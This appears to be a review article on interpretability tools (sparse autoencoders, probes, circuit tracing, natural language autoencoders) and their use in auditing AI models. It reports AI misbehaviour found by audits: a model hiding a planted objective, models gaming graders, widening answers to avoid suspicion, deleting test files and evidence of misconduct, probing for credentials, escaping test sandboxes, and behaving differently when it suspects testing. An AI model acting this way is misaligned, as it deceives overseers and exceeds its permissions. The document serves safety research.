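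Averaging over features can also overstate how interpretable a dictionary is, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in March 2025. Suppose a dictionary has 96,000 features that each respond to one pair of words, and 4,000 that nobody can interpret but that account for all of the reconstruction. If researchers weight every feature equally, 96% of the dictionary counts as interpretable. The DeepMind team recommends also weighting each feature by how often it is active.

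Korznikov and colleagues tried a different control on Gemma-2-2B. They compared normally trained SAEs with three baselines whose training was restricted. The first kept the feature directions at their random starting values, the second let the directions move but kept them close to those values, and the third kept the encoder's weights random. The table shows how they compare.

| Measure | Normal training | Partly random baselines |
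|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second baseline is only partly random, because training can still move its directions. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, and a direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its starting point. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero, so reaching 0.6 requires substantial learning. The results show that well-placed directions barely improve scores on these benchmarks, but they do not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

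### Different features from different starting points

If an SAE recovered the concepts a model uses, training it again should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

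By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries got bigger and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older penalty λ‖a‖₁ were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

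Unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A team that trains a single SAE and finds no feature for a dangerous concept therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as one useful way, among many, to divide up the activations.

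In the follow-up *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

Some of the instability also comes from comparing features one at a time. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. One SAE might describe the circle's plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues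 found different SAEs that recover the same small subspace but divide it differently.

This makes the instability less worrying for common concepts. It remains more of a concern for rare ones, because the least active features were also the least likely to reappear in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

### SAE features against plain probes

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful if its features made better detectors than an ordinary probe. The DeepMind team tested this on the task of detecting harmful intent in requests, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. They made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used source datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

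Probes that used only a few SAE features did worse on the new prompts than an ordinary linear probe, although the researchers had expected them to do better by ignoring accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but it did noticeably worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

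The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, so the test could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were meaningfully better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. Many were difficult, such as identifying which headlines had appeared on a front page.

For each task, they trained a probe on the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the final test result for a hypothetical practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

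The researchers expected SAEs to help more under harder conditions, so they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes did not improve results in any of these cases. They also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The feature did not respond to the French phrase.

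An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that use every token of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 tasks. The SAE probes beat ordinary probes that used only the last token 19.6% of the time, and this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind results, disputed what such tests show about SAEs, arguing that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of its features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that he would have accepted SAE probes doing slightly worse, but that a large gap suggests the SAE has failed to find the right concepts. He also said he had lowered his expectations because of many results together, including failures to remove knowledge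 from models.

Marks's argument has merit, since "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of features can express. But one of the DeepMind results does not depend on using few features. The team trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction x̂ instead of x. It scored only 0.002 lower than the probe on x for prompts like those in training, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. The part of x missing from the reconstruction contained information about harmful intent that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

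A developer has little reason to train an SAE to monitor a known kind of misuse, because the probe is more accurate and training an SAE takes a lot of compute up front. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of these results.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

The main reply is that these tests measure SAEs on the wrong kind of task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting harmful intent, from tasks where the goal is to find the concept. An auditor of a hiring model may not know which irrelevant property is influencing it, and so cannot collect labelled examples to train a probe, but an SAE can provide a list of candidates. According to the position paper, the negative results all concern known concepts, and recent positive results come from discovery.

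The DeepMind team's own work includes such a case. Their harmless and harmful requests came from different datasets, and an SAE feature for question marks separated the two unusually well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm, so the team cleaned the data. The cleaning also helped the ordinary probe in the later comparison, so that comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

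Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods than SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same conclusion.

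Similarly, an SAE feature for ungrammatical text did not match some of the labels in a standard test of English grammar, and those labels turned out to be doubtful. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. An ordinary probe also pointed to mislabelled sentences, although the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on them.

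SAEs still have some practical advantages for this work. An ordinary probe gives one direction, which may mix several causes, while an SAE separates them into candidate features. Public collections of labelled features already exist for some open models, and an investigator can use one to examine a dataset even if the data will go into a different model. The labels need checking, though. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

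Marks sees more value in using SAEs to remove a concept that developers know about but cannot isolate with labelled data. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that relied on gender when it read people's biographies. They looked through its SAE features and removed those related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from the property they wanted to predict. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

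The evidence supports using SAEs to suggest hypotheses, which an investigator must then test another way. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-task comparison, says that pursuing a more ambitious kind of SAE is still reasonable, but that this differs from believing current ones are great.

### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that connects features into a graph of the steps leading to one output.

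They use a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts what a feed-forward block will output from what goes in, so its features can take the block's place. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads the residual stream at layer k can contribute to the feed-forward output at layer k and at every later layer. The prediction for layer l is

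ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} W_{k→l} a_k,

where a_k holds the strengths of the features at layer k. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty for using many features.

Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the 50% figure is for harder predictions. Still, a graph of the replacement model alone would often explain a token that the original didn't choose.

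To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between the true and predicted outputs back in at every layer and token. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

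The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The connection from feature s to feature t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the strength of s and w is the weight between them. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for "say a sport" receives 6 from a feature for "plays" and 4 from an error node. The graph then explains 60% of the input. It cannot explain the rest, because error nodes have no incoming connections, and the trace stops there.

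A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

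One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows some features that estimate the size of the sum and others that work out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. To check this, the researchers reversed the features for a final 6 in the original model, which then answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, as one would expect if separate features handle the size, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9.

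By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6. The model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Across their prompts, the results of such interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so these checks did not test effects that depend on changing what the model attends to.

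Anthropic's researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the examples they chose to publish are successes. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, and the estimate doesn't measure how often a satisfying graph is wrong. A developer can use a graph to decide what to test next, but relying on it to make an edit would be risky without separate tests.

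The method has since become easier to use and somewhat more complete. Anthropic released software for open models and described the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the method to explain attention patterns, which the first version took as given. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

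### Training a model that is easier to trace

In an ordinary model, each component connects to many others, and researchers have to find the few connections that matter for a task. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to search.

The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers deleted only a circuit's components, performance on its task fell severely, even though the circuits made up a tiny fraction of the model. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks.

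The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model one by one, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M. But forcing weights to zero reduces what a model of a given size can do, so a company would have to give up some capability or spend more on training.

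A developer cannot apply this method directly to an existing model. The OpenAI researchers partly address this by training a sparse model alongside the existing one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each model into those of the other. The training aims to keep text predictions good when some layers come from one model and some from the other. A developer could use a circuit found in the sparse model to decide where to look in the original, but would still have to test it there because the original might do the same task differently.

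### When several explanations pass the same tests

A circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only valid one under a fixed set of standards. They trained small networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and searched for every explanation that met strict causal criteria. They found many circuits within a network that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit.

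A toy network shows how this can happen. Let the inputs a and b each be 0 or 1, and let

p = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a),

q = max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1).

Suppose two parts of a network, p and q, each equal 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, but p compares the inputs and q counts the 1s. The network outputs (p + q)/2 and treats anything above 0.25 as true. Deleting q lowers the output for a true case from 1 to 0.5, which still counts as true, so p looks like a complete explanation. Deleting p instead makes q look like a complete explanation for the same reason.

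A developer who believed the first explanation might try to disable the behaviour by deleting p, but the behaviour would continue. A necessity test like OpenAI's would reveal this mistake, because it requires the behaviour to fail when the circuit is removed. But Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible explanations can pass even stricter causal tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity in response. They had tested thousands of points in the image without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Researchers can make the same mistake with an SAE. If a team tests 131,072 features that are unrelated to deception and accepts any with a p-value below 0.01, about 1,300 will pass.

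Correcting for the number of tests was enough in the salmon study. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem, because for common questions the record of a model's computation fits more than one explanation. In the toy network, a researcher who has observed all four possible inputs and every internal value still cannot single out p or q as the circuit, and more data of the same kind would not help.

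Some researchers want interpretability claims to be treated as claims of statistical and causal inference. On this view, an explanation is an estimate that researchers must test against explicit alternatives and report with its uncertainty. Researchers studying a circuit would look for rival circuits that pass the same tests and repeat the search on new samples of text. Those studying SAEs would train several with different starting weights and compare them with SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

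Some of these controls are practical for small models. Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so a team could train five ordinary SAEs and five random baselines on the same hardware in five days.

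## Do internal methods help investigators find problems before release?

Before release, investigators can work with weaker evidence than a monitor needs, because a false lead only wastes their time. Suppose an interpretability tool produces 50 leads on an unreleased model, and each lead takes two hours to check. If five point to real problems, the team finds them in 100 hours of work. A monitor that automatically blocked requests with the same 10% precision would refuse nine harmless requests for every harmful one.

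This lower standard applies only if somebody checks the leads, and it doesn't address missed problems. A team that finds nothing suspicious inside a model has learned little unless it knows how often its tools detect a problem that is there. One way to measure this is to plant problems in models and count how often the tools find them.

### A model with a planted objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model that its developers have deliberately given a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its objective, starting with training on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The invented paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward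 models, the models that score answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could cause harm, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.

Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an investigator has to work out that the model is exploiting what it treats as known errors in reward models, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

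Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in the earlier work depended heavily on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents with SAEs. The agents succeeded when the SAE had been trained on the same data as the target model, and failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the invented paper. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data. A company that audits its own model can search that data directly, but an outside auditor may have no access to it.

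### Steering against awareness of being tested

Nobody knows in advance what problems a real model has, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's deception rate was low partly because it recognised the tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares SAE features in an early and a final version of the model on scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Several of the ten features that strengthened most between the two versions were for fake or fictional content.

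They then subtracted 14 directions from the final model's activations and measured the effect of each. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table shows the results on three sets of tests.

| Test | Unsteered answers that mentioned testing | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour, steered |
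|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. For most directions, the model then misbehaved in 5% of scenarios or fewer, and for several it never misbehaved. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without any steering.

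Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, or steering may have damaged the model and made it careless. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that not every disturbance of that size causes misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that no unrelated direction would. If a quarter of all features caused misbehaviour at that strength, a random sample of ten would still miss them all about 6% of the time. The four directions from contrasting prompts also varied in strength, and the control did not match them.

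A single direction may also represent more than one concept. Subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" direction could make the model less suspicious in general, and a less suspicious assistant might follow bad instructions in real use too. In longer, multi-turn tests, the steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. This could be because it was less suspicious in general or because it was less aware of being tested. Anthropic considers it less likely that the directions encode ethics as well as awareness, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour.

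In one example, researchers subtracted a direction associated with testing from the model's activations. The model did its routine work and then deleted files that recorded its own misconduct, without the written reasoning that usually comes before such an action. This result is hard to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

Evidence from unsteered models avoids this problem, but the effect is small. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention testing, the strength of four awareness features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance.

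The experiment therefore gives a reason to distrust the score of 0%, but 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to produce large effects without garbling the text. The true effect of awareness could also be larger, since steering may have removed only part of that awareness. Researchers could check this more directly with a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several models to act differently under evaluation.

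In 2026, Anthropic used a different control on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The control included random directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to ethics or testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Subtracting three directions related to awareness of testing or monitoring moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with users' misuse. The control directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

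In another experiment on the same model, a feature's label was a poor guide to the effect of steering with it. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. Subtracting and adding a feature for "unsafe and risky code" both reduced this behavior. The model tried ordinary methods when the feature was subtracted, and often refused the task as unsafe when it was added.

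### How a natural language autoencoder works

Investigators can use steering to test a suspicion they already have. SAE features can help them form one, but the features' labels are short and the dictionary may lack the relevant concept. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in a few short paragraphs.

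An NLA uses two more copies of the model under investigation, an activation verbalizer and a reconstructor. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the original model, scale it, and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's vector. The verbalizer then generates a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, takes z but not h as input and produces ĥ, an approximation of h.

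Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖².

A description that contains more of the information in the activation h should allow a better reconstruction, ĥ. The reconstructor learns through ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on −‖h − ĥ‖². Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer writes two descriptions. If the reconstructor turns the first into (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it turns the second into (1, 0), the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

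If the verbalizer starts as an unmodified copy of the model, it produces nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a token's vector. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be processing at the end of a text. The NLA typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in activations after this stage, and 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning.

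The two copies could in principle develop a private code that lets them reconstruct activations well but means nothing to a human reader. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the descriptions' ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

NLAs take much more compute than probes. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Agents' transcripts are often much longer than that, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of them.

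### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began. The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

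These references began before the prompts contained any plausible clue, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They got this hypothesis from the NLA and confirmed it by finding training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They might have found the fault without an NLA by searching the data for mismatched languages, but only if somebody had thought to do so.

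In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which traces the features behind one output, also showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

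The researchers also used NLAs to look for cases where the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's answers in each transcript and had another model grade the NLA description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description indicated it. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned testing.

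A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one description, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would still mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. In a control on 50 ordinary coding sessions, the grader flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true flag rate for such sessions could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

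Comparisons between conditions are more convincing. Steering the model toward awareness of testing raised the measure in all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

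Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take fewer resources. The researchers object that the question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and that a deceptive model might lie. These concerns are reasonable, but a direct question performed as well as the probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of models with hidden behaviours, so the two methods need to be compared here too.

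### When a fluent description is false

The verbalizer is a language model, and it can write a convincing description that is wrong. It might also infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this, because it only computes a weighted sum.

Some of the errors are easy to check. The researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim in its descriptions with the text. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description named a source the passage did not mention. Such an error can persist through training because the name of a related source still indicates to the reconstructor that the subject is Korean history. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

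Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference does not reliably identify individual errors. The researchers therefore looked for themes and repetition in the descriptions and put little weight on any single detail.

All these checks concern claims about the text, but an investigator mostly wants to know what the model was computing. No text can confirm a claim such as "the model suspects a trick". The rule about repetition may not apply to those claims, because a verbalizer that tends to mention tests could repeat the same mistake at every token.

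Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply by testing such claims in other ways. In one experiment, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, ran the originals and the edited versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

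This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the edit predicted a change in behaviour without mentioning odd numbers as the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the company's public interface. A similar edit, which replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse" in a poem, succeeded only about half the time.

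### Auditing agents with and without an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including Marks, used the model with the planted objective again to test whether NLAs make investigations more successful. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the auditing game. It could always talk to the target, and in different runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports, and the agent succeeded if it established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

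Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without any training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of this as a known reward model bias. The NLA had not been trained on documents about the invented paper, but it began as a copy of the target model, which had been trained on them. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They provided features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

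Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, it found the documents about the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the data, it did worse because it mostly looked in the later stages, and in this case the NLA helped. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

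The researchers also had knowledge that a real investigator would lack. They trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model included specific biases but not reward models. The audit of Opus 4.6 used descriptions from a middle-to-late layer, which may not have been the right place to look for an unknown problem. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The change was justified because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours NLAs. The benchmark has only one target model, so the result needs repeating on others.

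### Asking questions, reading words and averaging turns

An NLA describes whatever helps to reconstruct an activation, which may not be what the investigator wants to know. An activation oracle answers specific questions about an activation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on activations paired with questions and answers, and on other tasks such as classification and predicting the surrounding text. In one example, a model had learned to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed the word and the aim of the game.

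A question can also suggest a false answer to the oracle. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" based on the question alone. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question moved oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction, and the oracles confidently gave made-up answers. Their question-answering training used a single narrow dataset, so better training might reduce both problems.

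Another difficulty, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may answer from text it has reconstructed around an activation. An investigator could then get the same answer by giving the transcript to an ordinary language model. The paper proposes using better conversational training data and activations from several layers and tokens, but predicts that a better unsupervised training task would bring the largest improvements.

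*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which avoids free-form text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts, as *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains. For example, if a small push along some direction raises the score for "France" by 2 in one context and by 4 in another, the average is 3. Activations along that direction then count as ready to produce the word, even in a context where the model never writes it.

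The lens identifies a set of representations that the researchers call the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what they describe as higher-order cognitive functions. These experiments test whether the representations influence the model as well as whether the lens can decode them, but they don't test whether an auditor would find more problems with the lens than without it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, applies the lens to a small example on an open model.

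Any method based on what a model is ready to say may miss what the model cannot describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot describe its own hidden trigger for bad behaviour, although other methods can detect the trigger.

A more practical problem with using SAEs in audits is the amount of output. If 50 features are active at each token, a turn of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 feature activations to inspect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson report a preliminary experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with turn-averaged SAEs, which are trained on activations averaged over a whole message by the user or the model. An investigator would then have 50 features to read in the example above, instead of 50,000 activations. When the model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature corresponded to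 wrong answers to such puzzles, while the strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two kinds of SAE. It picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary features, which often identify particular words. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time, so they may suit a first look at many transcripts. However, averaging dilutes anything brief, as it did in Google's misuse probes, so one deceptive sentence in a long message could be missed.

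### Claude Mythos Preview and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic applied several of these tools together to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and measured SAE features for concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where, for instance, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying ones that remained.

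In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria a program would use to grade its work. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files because of a bug, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt became active. This led investigators to a fault in the training task. Anthropic sometimes fixed such problems, but did not train the model directly on feature activations.

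Internal methods added less in some of the most striking cases. In one, an early version of the model accidentally found the answer to a task, submitted it, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output included references to cheating. But the model had also written that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader of the transcript could have caught it.

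A case where the model deleted a test file is more useful, because the model never wrote about grading. The verbalizer referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature did. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE was too small to contain the concept. That may be right, but the SAE still did not confirm the verbalizer's result. The prompt had also mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer may have picked up on this without the model using it. The researchers did not test whether awareness of a grader influenced the deletion.

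The same uncertainty affects the figures for test awareness. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, compared with about 0.3% of turns in ordinary internal coding sessions. The gap suggests the verbalizer detects a real difference between tests and use, although the audits also had higher stakes. A separate probe for awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

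According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs later in 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and compromised outside organisations. Investigators can use records of a model's actions to establish whether it reached the internet, without reading its activations.

Internal methods could help more with finding out what the models believed about their situation. Anthropic explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. A model may therefore have done harm because it believed that real systems were part of a test, whereas the worry with Sonnet 4.5 was that it behaved well because it recognised a test. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to transcripts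 and to employees, who may share confidential information.

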